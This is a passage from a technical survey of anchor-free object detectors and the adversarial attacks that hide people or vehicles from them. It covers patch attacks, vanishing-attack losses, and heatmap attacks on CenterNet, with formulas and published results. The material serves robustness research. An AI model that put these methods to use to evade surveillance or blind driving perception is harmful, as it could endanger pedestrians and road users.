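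CenterNet cannot separate two objects of the same class whose centres fall in the same cell, because the heatmap can show only one peak there. Zhou and colleagues found 614 such pairs among the 860,001 objects in the COCO training set, which is less than 0.1%. They compared this with a grid of anchors at 15 shapes per position, where about 20% of objects, and 35% of small ones, had no anchor with an IoU above 0.5. The comparison is somewhat unfair to anchors, since an anchor-based detector assigns such an object to its best anchor and can still learn to detect it. The count of 614 also leaves out objects of different classes that share a cell. These get separate peaks but must share one size and one offset, because CenterNet predicts those only once per cell for all classes.

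The heatmap is also where most of CenterNet's errors come from. Zhou and colleagues replaced parts of the network's output with the correct values and measured AP again:

| Outputs replaced with correct values | AP on COCO |
|---|---|
| None | 36.3% |
| Size | 41.9% |
| Heatmap | 54.2% |
| Heatmap and size | 83.1% |
| Heatmap, size and offset | 99.5% |

Correcting the heatmap raised AP by 17.9 points, while correcting the sizes raised it by 5.6. Both need to be right, because a correct peak with the wrong size still gives a poor box.

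CenterNet was fast for its accuracy. With DLA-34, it reached an AP of 37.4% at 52 images per second, compared with 33.0% at 20 images per second for YOLOv3. It can also use the same peak to predict other properties, such as an object's distance, its 3D size or the positions of a person's joints. The survey *One-Stage Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes this as an advantage for driving, where a system often needs several geometric measurements of each object. *Tracking Objects as Points* (2020) extends CenterNet to video by giving the network the previous frame and a heatmap of the objects already tracked. Because the detector reads predictions only where it finds a peak, a missing peak would remove all of an object's predictions.

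### CornerNet and the other CenterNet

CornerNet also detects keypoints in heatmaps, but it represents each object by the top-left and bottom-right corners of its box. It therefore needs two sets of heatmaps and a way to pair the corners. For each corner, the network predicts an extra number, called an embedding. Training pulls the embeddings of an object's two corners together and pushes those of different objects apart. At test time, the detector pairs corners whose embeddings are close.

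The corner of a box often lies on the background, as it does when the box surrounds a ball. Law and Deng therefore added corner pooling. For each possible top-left corner, it takes the strongest features along the row to the right and along the column below, then adds them. Features far along the box's edges can then affect the corner's score.

Law and Deng suggested that corners should be easier to find than centres, because a corner depends on two sides of the box and a centre on all four. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. With the same Hourglass-104 backbone, their CenterNet had an AP of 42.2%, compared with 40.6% for Law and Deng's corner-based CornerNet, and ran almost twice as fast. However, the comparison does not isolate the choice of keypoints, because CornerNet can also fail by pairing the wrong corners.

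Duan, Bai and colleagues (2019) tried to fix that failure with *CenterNet*. They found that about a third of CornerNet's boxes barely overlapped any real object, with an IoU below 0.05. CenterNet adds a third heatmap for centres and keeps the box formed by a pair of corners only if a centre point of the same class lies in the middle of it. The middle is the central third of the width and height for small boxes, and the central fifth for large ones. The box's final confidence is the average score of its two corners and centre.

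The two CenterNets appeared in the same month but work differently. Zhou's version finds an object's centre and predicts the size of the box there. Duan's version builds the box from two corners and uses the centre only to accept or reject it. It takes the 70 highest-scoring points of each kind and removes duplicates with soft-NMS, which lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them. Duan's version was more accurate, with an AP of up to 47.0%, but took 340 milliseconds per image with its larger backbone.

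Papers on attacks don't always distinguish Zhou's CenterNet from Duan's. Winter and colleagues describe anchor-free one-stage detectors as predicting properties "like center points and dimensions", which fits Zhou's design, but cite Duan's paper for CenterNet. The description of how the detector removes duplicates is often a better clue to the version than the citation. Arani and colleagues, for example, list max pooling, which points to Zhou's. The difference matters for attacks because Duan's detector can lose an object when any one of three points disappears, whereas Zhou's depends on the centre alone. Below, "CenterNet" means Zhou's version unless otherwise stated.

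### FCOS predicts from every point inside an object

FCOS, short for "fully convolutional one-stage detector", also appeared in 2019. *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* (2020) describes how FCOS predicts a box at each point of a feature map, using the distances from that point to the four sides of the object. Suppose a point lies at (152, 248) in the earlier photograph. The person's box runs from (121.2, 142.4) to (201.2, 342.4), so the correct distances are 30.8 pixels to the left side, 105.6 to the top, 49.2 to the right and 94.4 to the bottom. These four distances define the box completely, without any preset width or height.

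FCOS makes predictions on five grids with strides of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 pixels, according to *LipSSD* (2026), which applies a robustness method to the detector. The finer grids detect small objects and the coarser ones detect large objects. If a point lies inside several overlapping objects, FCOS assigns it to the smallest.

FCOS can train many points to detect the same person, whereas CenterNet has a single positive cell for that person. For example, 60 points on the stride-16 grid lie inside the person's box. Points near the edge tend to produce worse boxes, so FCOS also predicts a "centre-ness" score, which is close to 1 near the middle of an object and falls towards 0 at its edge. FCOS multiplies the class score by centre-ness, which lowers the ranking of boxes from points near the edge. NMS then removes most of the duplicates.

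Centre-ness and YOLOv4's objectness both multiply a class score, but objectness estimates whether an object is present, while centre-ness estimates how close a point is to the object's centre. An attacker who could push either one close to zero would hide the object, even if the class score were high.

### YOLO without anchors

*Continuous Human Action Recognition for Human-Machine Interaction* (2022), a review, describes YOLOX, released in 2021, as an anchor-free adaptation of the YOLO series. Ultralytics, a company that develops widely used YOLO software, released YOLOv8 in 2023. According to the company's *YOLO26 vs YOLOv8*, YOLOv8's head computes classes and boxes in separate branches, and dropping anchors helped the model handle datasets with objects of different proportions. YOLO11, released in September 2024, kept the anchor-free design.

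YOLOv8 and YOLO11 predict the distance from a grid point to each side of the box, as FCOS does, but they express each distance as a set of probabilities. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, give the formula as

$$d = \sum_{i=0}^{K-1} i \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(z)_i$$

$K$ is usually 16, so the network outputs 16 numbers $z$ for each side and converts them into probabilities for distances of 0 to 15 grid cells. The predicted distance $d$ is the average of these distances, weighted by probability. For the point at (152, 248), the left side of the person is 30.8 pixels away, or 1.925 cells at a stride of 16. The network could represent this distance with a probability of 0.925 for two cells and 0.075 for one.

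This method, named after the distribution focal loss that trains it, limits box size. With 16 values, no side can be more than 15 cells from the point. On the coarsest grid, with a stride of 32, that is 480 pixels, so a box can be at most 960 pixels wide. The method also makes the network larger. Removing it from the smallest YOLO11 model reduced the number of weights from 2.6 million to 2.3 million and computation by 20%. YOLO26, the successor to YOLO11, returns to predicting one number per side.

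During training, these detectors need a rule for choosing which points should detect each object. Recent YOLO versions use task-aligned learning, which selects the grid points inside the true box whose current class scores and predicted boxes best fit the object. In YOLO26's standard head, the rule selects at most ten points per object. Unlike the anchor-matching rules, its choice can change as the network learns.

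The rule can exclude very small objects. If the finest grid has a point every 8 pixels, an object 5 pixels wide and 6 high may fall between the points, so the detector learns nothing from it. To avoid this, when YOLO26 looks for points it enlarges any side shorter than the finest stride, usually to the stride of the next grid, but it still trains the network to predict the object's true size. CenterNet doesn't have this problem because it rounds every centre to a cell.

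For a 640 × 640 image, YOLO26 has

$$80^2 + 40^2 + 20^2 = 8{,}400$$

candidates, one for each point on three grids. With three anchors per position, the same grids would have 25,200. Each candidate in YOLO26 consists of four box numbers and one score per class, so on COCO it has 84 numbers compared with YOLOv4's 85. The missing number is objectness. An attack that lowers objectness in YOLOv4 therefore has no direct equivalent here and has to lower the class scores instead.

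### One-to-one assignment and detection without NMS

If a detector is trained to detect the same person from ten points, it will normally produce several good boxes for that person and need NMS to remove the extras. YOLOv10 doesn't need this step. It trains two heads on the same backbone and neck. The one-to-many head learns from several points per object, as before, while the one-to-one head learns from a single point per object. At test time, YOLOv10 uses only the one-to-one head.

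The one-to-many head trains on several positive points per object, which gives the shared layers more to learn from. The one-to-one head learns to give one point per object a high score and the others low scores, even those that also lie on the object. This is stricter than CenterNet's training, which also has one positive point per object but barely penalises high scores beside it. CenterNet therefore still needs the peak test, whereas the one-to-one head's candidates only need to be ranked by score.

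YOLO26, which came out in January 2026, uses the same two-head design. For each object, its one-to-one head first selects the seven most suitable points, then keeps the best one. The head returns at most 300 detections. Jocher and colleagues argue that YOLOv10 undertrained its one-to-one head by giving both heads equal weight throughout training. They use a changing weight instead:

$$L_{\text{total}} = \alpha(t)\,L_{\text{one-to-many}} + (1 - \alpha(t))\,L_{\text{one-to-one}}$$

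The weight $\alpha(t)$ falls steadily during training, so the emphasis shifts from the one-to-many head to the one-to-one head.

Removing NMS costs a little accuracy. A documentation page, Ultralytics' *Get Started*, gives the COCO scores of both heads for each of the five model sizes:

| Model | AP with NMS | AP without NMS |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO26n | 40.9 | 40.1 |
| YOLO26s | 48.6 | 47.8 |
| YOLO26m | 53.1 | 52.5 |
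| YOLO26l | 55.0 | 54.4 |
| YOLO26x | 57.5 | 56.9 |

The YOLO26 abstract gives speeds of 1.7 to 11.8 milliseconds per image on an Nvidia T4 graphics card. These speeds are for the head without NMS, but the abstract lists them next to the slightly higher scores of the other head.

Whether a YOLO26 detector runs NMS depends on its settings and on the software that runs the model. The June 2026 paper describes the one-to-one head as the default, but the documentation lists the one-to-many head with NMS as the default, and users have to switch NMS off themselves. Some software for running the model on other devices lacks an operation that the one-to-one head requires, so the export tool switches to the version with NMS. A test of an attack on YOLO26 is hard to interpret unless it states which head it used, because an attack designed to overload NMS can't do so if the detector doesn't run it.

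As of late 2026, YOLO26 was Ultralytics' latest released version. The company had announced YOLO27 and published preliminary benchmarks, but had not set a launch date or released the weights.

### What counts as anchor-free

Researchers define "anchor-free" in different ways. Xie and colleagues say that an anchor-free detector finds the keypoints of objects and then works out how far each object extends. This describes CenterNet and CornerNet well but YOLOv8 less well, because YOLOv8 makes predictions at ordinary grid points. A broader definition covers any detector that does not start from boxes with preset shapes, which includes all the detectors in this section so far.

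Anchor-based and anchor-free detectors are more alike than their names may suggest. Zhou and colleagues describe a centre point as "a single shape-agnostic anchor", and Jocher and colleagues call YOLO26's grid points "anchor centers", although no anchor boxes surround them. A RetinaNet with one square anchor per position makes as many predictions as an anchor-free detector on the same grids. However, RetinaNet uses the preset square's overlap with an object to decide whether the anchor should detect that object, while CenterNet uses only the position of the object's centre.

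Papers disagree about whether the original YOLO from 2015 used anchors. Law and Deng write that it predicted box coordinates directly and that the family adopted anchors only with YOLO9000. Duan and colleagues describe it as using "fewer anchor boxes", apparently counting its grid cells as anchors. But those cells limited where a box could be centred, not its shape, so the original YOLO was anchor-free under the broader test. The family then used anchors for several years before dropping them.

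DETR, a transformer-based detector, starts from a fixed number of learned vectors, called object queries, instead of a grid of anchors or a heatmap. It turns each query into a box or a prediction of "no object". During training, an algorithm finds the best one-to-one pairing between predictions and true objects, so DETR doesn't need NMS either. Winter and colleagues classify it as anchor-free and one-stage, while Arani and colleagues put it in a category of its own. The anchor-free label is less clear for a later version, DAB-DETR, which makes the queries "learnable anchor boxes" and adjusts them layer by layer. These boxes are not preset by hand, but they give the detector a box to start from.

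Two-stage detectors can be anchor-free too. DeNet, which Law and Deng discuss as a forerunner of CornerNet, estimates how likely each location is to be one of the four corners of a box. It combines the likely corners into regions, and a second stage classifies each region. CenterNet2 uses a centre-based first stage to propose regions and a second stage to classify them, so in this respect it is closer to Faster R-CNN than to the original CenterNet.

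| | With anchor boxes | Without anchor boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One-stage | YOLOv4, SSD, RetinaNet | Original YOLO, CornerNet, both CenterNets, FCOS, YOLOX, YOLOv8, YOLOv10, YOLO11, YOLO26, DETR |
| Two-stage | Faster R-CNN | DeNet, CenterNet2 |

"One-stage" and "anchor-free" are separate properties. An experiment that finds CenterNet more or less robust than Faster R-CNN can't show which property is responsible, because the two detectors differ in both. Comparing RetinaNet with FCOS comes closer to isolating the effect of anchors, if both use the same backbone and similar training.

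## Why hiding an object means suppressing many scores at once

Faster R-CNN, YOLOv4 and most other detectors predict several good boxes for the same object and delete the extras in a later step. If an attack suppresses only the best box, one of the extras can keep the object in the output. The detector's design determines how many of these boxes an attacker has to suppress and which scores the attack has to lower.

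### How another box takes over

*Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim et al., 2019) explains why detectors are harder to fool than image classifiers. Hundreds or thousands of a detector's candidates usually overlap an object. If an attack suppresses only one, NMS picks another to represent the object. To erase the object, the attack has to fool every overlapping candidate at once.

Suppose three boxes surround the same person, overlap each other heavily, and face a confidence threshold of 0.5:

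| | Clean image | Attack on box A only | Attack on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of box A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Score of box B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Score of box C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Final output | Box A | Box B | No box |

On the clean image, NMS keeps A and deletes B and C. When the attack lowers A's score to 0.10, the threshold removes A before NMS runs, so NMS keeps B and the detector still reports the person with a confidence of 0.80. Xu, Wang and Lu (2026) call this "detection regeneration" in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*

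The replacement box may fit the person less well. Cao and colleagues argue that attacks on scores alone tend to suppress the best-fitting boxes and leave looser ones with moderate confidence. Seven of the nine earlier patch attacks they list use only scores in their loss. When Cao and colleagues attacked only the fit, measured by IoU, it fell to about 0.6 but the confidence stayed high, and the attack failed on every image. Their loss multiplies objectness, class score and IoU, so it targets boxes that have high confidence and fit well.

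Wu and colleagues deal with the redundancy by adding up a penalty over all candidates:

$$L = \sum_i \max(s_i + 1,\ 0)^2$$

Here $s_i$ is the raw score of candidate $i$, and a positive score means the detector reports an object there. Candidates with scores of 2, 0.5, −0.5 and −3 contribute 9, 2.25, 0.25 and 0. The attack therefore pushes the most confident candidates down hardest, pushes borderline ones down less, and does not push those already well below zero. Other attacks minimise only the highest score in the image, so the gradient at each step comes from a single box. Once that box's score falls below another's, the next step lowers the new highest score.

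Wu and colleagues used their loss to train patches on 10,000 COCO photographs, placing the patches over people's bodies. The table gives the AP for people. Both versions of Faster R-CNN use a ResNet-50 backbone, and one adds a feature pyramid.

| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN with feature pyramid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 81.6 | 78.7 | 82.2 |
| Plain grey | 48.0 | 65.6 | 45.9 | 50.0 |
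| Trained on the same detector | 10.7 | 17.8 | 24.5 | 23.5 |
| Trained on YOLOv2 | 10.7 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 21.5 |

The grey patch measures the damage from covering part of the body, which for Faster R-CNN accounts for more than half of the total drop. The trained patches do much more damage, and the YOLOv2 patch works about as well on the other detectors as their own patches do. The redundancy therefore doesn't stop a single pattern from lowering many scores at once.

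The patches were less effective in the real world. When a volunteer wore sweatshirts printed with the YOLOv2 pattern, YOLOv2 predicted no box for the volunteer in about half of the photographs, and the shirts worked less well on other detectors. AP fell further than you would expect from this success rate because detectors that did find the wearer often returned several boxes that each covered only part of the person.

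An earlier attack, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), provides more direct evidence for the redundancy argument because Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) varied the number of candidates it attacked. In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, they gave each of Faster R-CNN's proposals a random wrong label, then changed the image to lower the correct class's score and raise the wrong one's. Each step used only the proposals that the network still classified correctly.

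The altered image produced new proposals, which the detector could still classify correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore raised the NMS threshold in the proposal stage from 0.7 to 0.9 while computing the attack. This increased the average number of proposals from about 300 to 3,000, so almost any new box would lie close to one they had already attacked. The attack became stronger as the number of proposals grew. With the dense set, it reduced the mAP of a Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC from 69.14 to 5.92. Shuffling the rows and columns of the same perturbation left mAP at 68.68, so the damage came from the pattern, not the amount of noise.

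### Which score an attacker has to lower

Because YOLOv4 multiplies objectness by class probability, an attacker can hide an object by lowering either one, as *We Can Always Catch You* (2021) points out for the YOLO family. If a detected person has an objectness of 0.9 and a class probability of 0.95, the confidence is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Lowering objectness to 0.2 reduces the confidence to 0.19, below most thresholds, even though the class probability, the chance that any object there is a person, is still 0.95.

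Low objectness keeps the confidence for every class low, whereas lowering only the probability of "person" allows the probabilities of other classes to rise. If the probability of "teddy bear" reaches 0.8 while objectness stays at 0.9, the detector reports a teddy bear with a confidence of 0.72, and the attack has mislabelled the person instead of hiding them.

| Detector | Final confidence of a box | What hides the object |
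|---|---|---|
| YOLOv4 | Objectness × class probability | Lowering either score |
| FCOS | Class score × centre-ness | Lowering either score |
| CenterNet | Heatmap score for the class | Lowering the peak and the high scores around it |
| YOLOv8, YOLO26 | Class score | Lowering the class score |
| Faster R-CNN | Class probability | Losing the proposals or lowering the class probability |

Each row describes what an attack must do to one candidate. For every detector except CenterNet and the one-to-one version of YOLO26, training encourages several candidates to respond to the same object, so the attack must suppress all of them. Even in CenterNet, a neighbouring cell can become the new peak if the attack lowers only the centre cell's score.

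In the cloak study, FCOS was the detector most vulnerable to printed posters of the YOLOv2 patch, although Wu and colleagues had never trained a patch on an anchor-free model. They suggest that the poster lowers centre-ness by covering the middle of the body. That can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary posters in the same place did not fool FCOS, and it resisted the printed shirts well.

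*TACO* (2024) describes a camouflage texture designed to hide a truck from YOLOv8, which has no objectness score. Its loss lowers the class scores of boxes over the truck, including scores for classes other than "truck", so that the detector doesn't report the vehicle as something else. Another term makes the boxes fit less well.

In *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024) needed three versions of the same loss to attack 28 real-time detectors. For YOLOv7, they minimised the highest objectness over all anchor boxes. For YOLOv8, YOLOv9, YOLO-NAS and the transformer-based RT-DETR, they minimised the highest class score. YOLOv10 has two heads, so they minimised the sum of the highest class scores from each. All three versions used the raw scores, before the sigmoid. A sigmoid is almost flat near 1, with a slope of only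 about 0.001 at an objectness of 0.999, so using its output would leave the attack with a very weak gradient.

The larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models, which have no objectness score, were the most resistant to patches trained on other architectures, though patches still lowered their accuracy. But these models also differ from YOLOv7 in their backbones and training, so the result doesn't show that removing objectness made them more resistant.

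### Attacks on objectness in earlier YOLO versions

The best-known comparison of the two scores is from 2019, when YOLOv2 was still in common use. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a printable patch, about 40 cm square, for a person to hold in front of their body. They trained versions that minimised the highest objectness, the score for "person", or the product of the two. They then measured how many of the people whom YOLOv2 found in unaltered photographs it could still find with each patch:

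| Patch | People still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Minimises class score | 77.58% |
| Minimises the product | 39.31% |
| Minimises objectness | 26.46% |

The class patch did only slightly better than random noise. Thys and colleagues found that minimising the class score tended to turn the patch into an object of another class. One patch trained on the product looked like a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 detected it as one. They add that such a patch transfers less well to detectors that weren't trained on the other class.

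The product did worse than objectness alone, which is surprising because it includes both scores. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) reports a similar experiment with cars and offers an explanation. Patches trained on the product hardly lowered objectness, apparently because the class score was easier to lower.

The gradient of the product helps to explain this. If objectness is $o$ and class probability is $c$, the gradients of $oc$ with respect to the two raw scores are

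$$oc(1-o) \quad \text{and} \quad oc(1-c)$$

With $o = 0.9$ and $c = 0.8$, these are 0.072 and 0.144, so the class score gets twice the weight. If $c$ falls to 0.5 while $o$ stays at 0.9, the class score gets five times the weight. If pixels affect both raw scores about equally, the attack will mostly lower whichever score is already lower. When that is the class score, another class can end up with the highest score.

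The TOG vanishing attack by Chow and colleagues gives YOLOv3's training loss a new target, an image with no objects. No candidate then has a match, so all the terms drop out except the one for the objectness of unmatched candidates:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{S} -\log(1 - \hat{C}_i)$$

$\hat{C}_i$ is the objectness of candidate $i$, and $S$ is the number of candidates. The attack lowers this loss and therefore every objectness score. The gradient with respect to each raw score equals $\hat{C}_i$, so a candidate with an objectness of 0.9 has 90 times the weight of one with 0.01. As the highest scores fall, the candidates that could replace them get a larger share of the gradient. Chow and colleagues later found that the attack sharply reduced the number of detected objects at every confidence threshold they tried.

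Under TOG's mislabelling attack, the detector reports about as many objects as before. When Chow and colleagues targeted the class that the detector scored as least likely, fewer than 80% of objects received that label, but almost all lost their correct label.

A later comparison used YOLOv4 and driving scenes. Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, ran ten steps of PGD on each term of the training loss, with a limit of 8 brightness levels per pixel. They used the KITTI driving dataset and COCO_traffic, a set of COCO images with eight traffic-related classes. The table shows how far mAP fell, in points:

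| Loss term attacked | KITTI (clean mAP 80.10) | COCO_traffic (clean mAP 66.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Box position | 10.66 | 3.24 |
| Class | 9.59 | 3.58 |
| Objectness | 55.83 | 47.08 |
| All three | 55.48 | 46.88 |

Choi and Tian describe the objectness attack as 45.17% more effective on KITTI, but that figure is the difference in points between 55.83 and 10.66. The gap was already large at a limit of 2 levels, where the detector lost 42.64 points under the objectness attack and 0.87 under the class attack. Adding the other two terms to objectness made no useful difference.

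They suggest that objectness matters more because the class and box predictions depend on it. Redundancy is another likely reason. The class and box terms cover only matched candidates, so attacking those terms can leave nearby unmatched candidates with the right class and a good box, and NMS can then select one of them.

Choi and Tian's objectness attack raises the ordinary objectness loss, with the real objects as its target. This pushes objectness down for matched candidates but up for the far more numerous unmatched ones, and their example images contain many false boxes. The attack therefore mixes vanishing and fabrication, so the result does not mean that it hid most of the objects. TOG's vanishing attack, by contrast, lowers objectness everywhere. Choi and Tian also trained YOLOv4 on images altered by the objectness attack, which made it more robust.

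These comparisons use YOLO versions released between 2016 and 2020. The results still apply to systems that run those versions, but not directly to newer heads without an objectness score. The finding that an attack should cover every candidate that could detect the object is more lasting, because an attacker can also do this with class scores.

### Whether a second stage is a second barrier

Faster R-CNN scores a region twice, and an attacker can hide a person by defeating either stage. The person appears in the output only if a suitable proposal reaches the second stage and the second stage then recognises the person.

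To create a false object in a two-stage detector, an attack has to change the output of both stages. Suppose it makes the region proposal network (RPN) propose a patch of empty sky as an object. If the second stage gives that region a probability of 0.95 for "background", no class can score above 0.05, and the detector reports no object there.

However, the proposal stage filters weakly, because it passes on its top 300 proposals no matter how low their scores are. In a photograph with a few objects, many of those proposals will contain only background, so a false object may get through without the attack raising its score. The same rule makes it harder to hide an object by lowering its objectness, because the proposals around it must rank below 300 others. Lowering all the scores by the same amount doesn't change the ranking.

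Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, tested an attack called R-AP that targets only the RPN. One part of its loss lowers the objectness of proposals that score above 0.4 and overlap a real object. The other part pushes the corrections to those boxes towards very large values, so that even a proposal with a high score no longer surrounds the object. On 3,000 COCO images, the attack reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 59.2 to 5.1 with a VGG-16 backbone and from 64.8 to 17.3 with ResNet-152. Random noise lowered mAP by less than one point.

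The misplaced boxes probably did more damage than the lower scores. Li and colleagues set the target for the corrections to 100,000, which gives the box part of the loss a gradient of about 200,000 for each correction. The gradient of the objectness part is less than 1 for each raw score, so when the attack adds the two parts, the box part should almost entirely determine how the pixels change.

DAG takes the proposals as given and attacks the second stage, changing how it classifies them. Chow and colleagues ran both attacks on the same Faster R-CNN, which had an mAP of 67.37 on clean images. R-AP reduced it to 4.78 and DAG to 3.56, so targeting either stage was enough to make the detector fail. However, neither experiment fully isolates a stage, because both stages use features from the same backbone. A perturbation designed for the RPN also changes what the second stage receives. DAG also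 aims for wrong labels, so its low mAP does not mean that the objects went undetected.

The TOG results allow a rough test of this argument. If a second stage makes vanishing easier and fabrication harder, Faster R-CNN should do worse than one-stage detectors under vanishing attacks and better under fabrication attacks. As predicted, among the five detectors trained on PASCAL VOC, Faster R-CNN had the lowest mAP under vanishing (0.14) and the highest under fabrication (1.24). SSD512 had 6.23 and 0.50, and the more accurate of two YOLOv3 models had 0.32 and 0.25.

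But this is weak support, because all the fabrication scores are close to zero. In their first report on TOG, Chow and colleagues used a different loss for fabrication, and the same type of YOLOv3 kept an mAP of 1.41, more than Faster R-CNN kept in the later results. Changing the loss had a larger effect than changing the number of stages. mAP also measures fabrication only indirectly, since it depends on how the false boxes rank against the real ones as well as on how many there are.

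A second stage gives an attacker another way to hide an object. In principle it also makes a false object harder to create, but at this attack strength it offered almost no protection against false objects. A better test would use weaker attacks and count the false boxes that reach and pass each stage.

### Which people are hard to hide

In a September 2026 study, Xu and colleagues asked whether they could tell, before running an attack, how hard a person would be to hide. They fine-tuned YOLOv8s, a small version of YOLOv8, on BDD100K, a large set of driving scenes, and on EventPed, a more difficult pedestrian dataset.

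For each person, they take the candidate that best matches them before NMS and compare its confidence $s$ with the detection threshold $\tau$. The margin is

$$g = \log s - \log \tau$$

They then measure how steeply the margin falls as the image changes in the most damaging direction, $b$, and how much that slope changes along the way, $\kappa$. The estimated distance to the point where the candidate drops below the threshold is

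$$r = \frac{2g}{b + \sqrt{b^2 - 2\kappa g}}$$

For example, a person detected with a confidence of 0.8 at a threshold of 0.25 has a margin of 1.16. If $b = 2$ and the slope is constant, the distance is 0.58. If the slope becomes gentler, with $\kappa = 1$, the distance rises to 0.71. A person is therefore hard to hide when the detector is confident and changes to the image lower that confidence only slowly, so two people detected with the same confidence can differ greatly in how hard they are to hide.

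Xu and colleagues compared this estimate with the number of steps that two white-box attacks needed, with a limit of 500. For PGD, the rank correlation (1 means the same order) was 0.975 on BDD100K and above 0.92 on EventPed. For a version of TOG, it was about 0.61 on BDD100K and at least 0.70 on EventPed. On BDD100K, using the estimates to give difficult images more steps saved an average of 11.42 steps per image with PGD at the same success rate, but only 2.36 with TOG.

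The estimate closely matches the results for PGD, even though it considers only one candidate per person and ignores the others that could replace it. If those candidates reacted independently to the attack, the estimate should often be wrong. The match suggests that the scores of overlapping candidates tend to rise and fall together, which is plausible because the candidates rely on many of the same pixels and features. An attacker still has to suppress all of them, but a change that suppresses one may also largely suppress the rest. The correlation measures only the order of difficulty, so the other candidates could still add steps to every attack.

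Xu and colleagues attribute the weaker match for TOG partly to interactions between candidates and to boxes that reappear after NMS. Consistent with this explanation, the correlation for TOG on BDD100K fell from 0.74 for images with one person to 0.50 for images with three, but on EventPed it rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.75.

The study counts an attack as successful if at least one person in the image is no longer detected, so it gives each image the difficulty score of the person who is easiest to hide. Hiding everyone in a group would also require suppressing the candidates around the person who is hardest to hide.

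## Attacks on the CenterNet heatmap

To hide an object from CenterNet, an attacker has to suppress both its peak and the heatmap cells that could replace it. One group published the first attacks designed for an anchor-free detector in four papers between 2020 and 2023. Their category-wise attack, which targets all objects of a class at once, reduces CenterNet's mAP almost to zero, but the experiments provide less evidence about the heatmap itself than the size of that drop suggests.

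### What carries over from attacks on proposals

DAG attacks Faster R-CNN by relabeling its proposals, but CenterNet makes no proposals. Xie and colleagues conclude that attacks on anchor-based detectors can't be applied directly to anchor-free ones. This holds for attacks on the region proposal network, but less so for attacks that need only class scores or a training loss, since an attacker can treat high-scoring points as proposals.

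Results for FCOS support this. In *LipSSD*, DAG cut the detector's mAP on KITTI driving scenes from 78.7% to 37.3%. Under the same perturbation limit, PGD on the class loss cut it to 35.1% and PGD on the box loss to 36.9%. DAG, the adapted proposal attack, was therefore nearly as strong as the other two. But FCOS learns to detect an object from many points, so it resembles a proposal-based detector more than CenterNet does.

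Attacking a detector's box predictions can reduce its accuracy more than attacking its class predictions. On LARD, a dataset of runways seen from approaching aircraft, the class attack reduced the mAP of FCOS from 96.5% to 16.0%, and the box attack reduced it to 2.2%. The category-wise attack on CenterNet uses only the class scores in the heatmap, not the size and offset predictions.

### Why attacking the detected centres is not enough

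The obvious attack on CenterNet is to find every cell that produces a correct detection and change the image until another class scores highest there. Researchers who tried this report that CenterNet still found the objects and that mAP barely fell.

The first is that a neighbouring cell detects the object instead. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Local Attack*, found that the attack raised the scores of some background cells next to the old centre, which then produced detections of the correct class. The new box is almost the same as the old one. For a person 80 pixels wide and 200 high, moving the centre one cell sideways shifts the box by 4 pixels, so a box of the same size has an IoU of 0.90 with the old one. CenterNet's training makes this likely because it barely penalises high scores beside a centre.

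The second is that new centres appear on parts of the object. *Category-wise Attack* (Liao, Wang et al., 2020) shows a person whose original centre has disappeared, while new peaks have formed in the middle of the upper and lower halves of the body. CenterNet labels both as people. A box around exactly half of the person would have an IoU of 0.5 with the true box, which is the usual threshold, so the new detections preserve mAP only if one of their boxes covers more than half of the person.

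They add that something similar happened with DAG, so the problem is not unique to heatmaps.

Most of the replacement cells had scores just below CenterNet's threshold for displaying a detection, which was 0.3 in these experiments. Xie and colleagues call them "runner-up pixels", although they are heatmap cells, not image pixels. The attack targets every cell that scores above 0.1. If the cells around a person's centre score 0.62, 0.28, 0.22, 0.15 and 0.06, CenterNet displays a detection only for the first, but the attack targets the first four.

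Xie and colleagues measured how much the runner-up cells matter by varying the attack threshold for CenterNet with a ResNet-18 backbone on PASCAL VOC. Lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 increased the relative drop in mAP by more than 10 percentage points, to about 90%. If the increase was not much more than 10 points, attacking only the displayed cells had already removed most of the mAP. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that such an attack barely lowers mAP. That statement may describe the example photographs better than the whole dataset.

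### The category-wise attack

Xie and colleagues write the attack as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_r \|r\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_j f_j(x+r, s) \neq C_i \quad \text{for all } s \in S_i \text{ and all } i$$

Here $x$ is the image and $r$ the perturbation. $S_i$ is the set of target cells for class $C_i$, including the runner-up cells, and $f_j(x+r, s)$ is the score of class $j$ at cell $s$ in the altered image. The attack looks for the smallest change to the image that leaves no target cell with its original class scoring highest. The number $p$ determines how the size of the change is measured. With $p = \infty$ the attack limits the largest change to any pixel, and with $p = 0$ it limits how many pixels change.

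The condition doesn't guarantee that an object disappears. CenterNet finds peaks in each class layer separately, so a cell that scores 0.5 for "dog" and 0.4 for "person" could produce both detections. An object can also keep its box but change class.

The dense version of the attack uses $p = \infty$ and builds on PGD. For each class, it adds up the classification loss over all the target cells and computes the gradient $g_i$ with respect to the image. It then combines the classes:

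$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \frac{\epsilon}{N}\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_i \frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|_\infty}\right)$$

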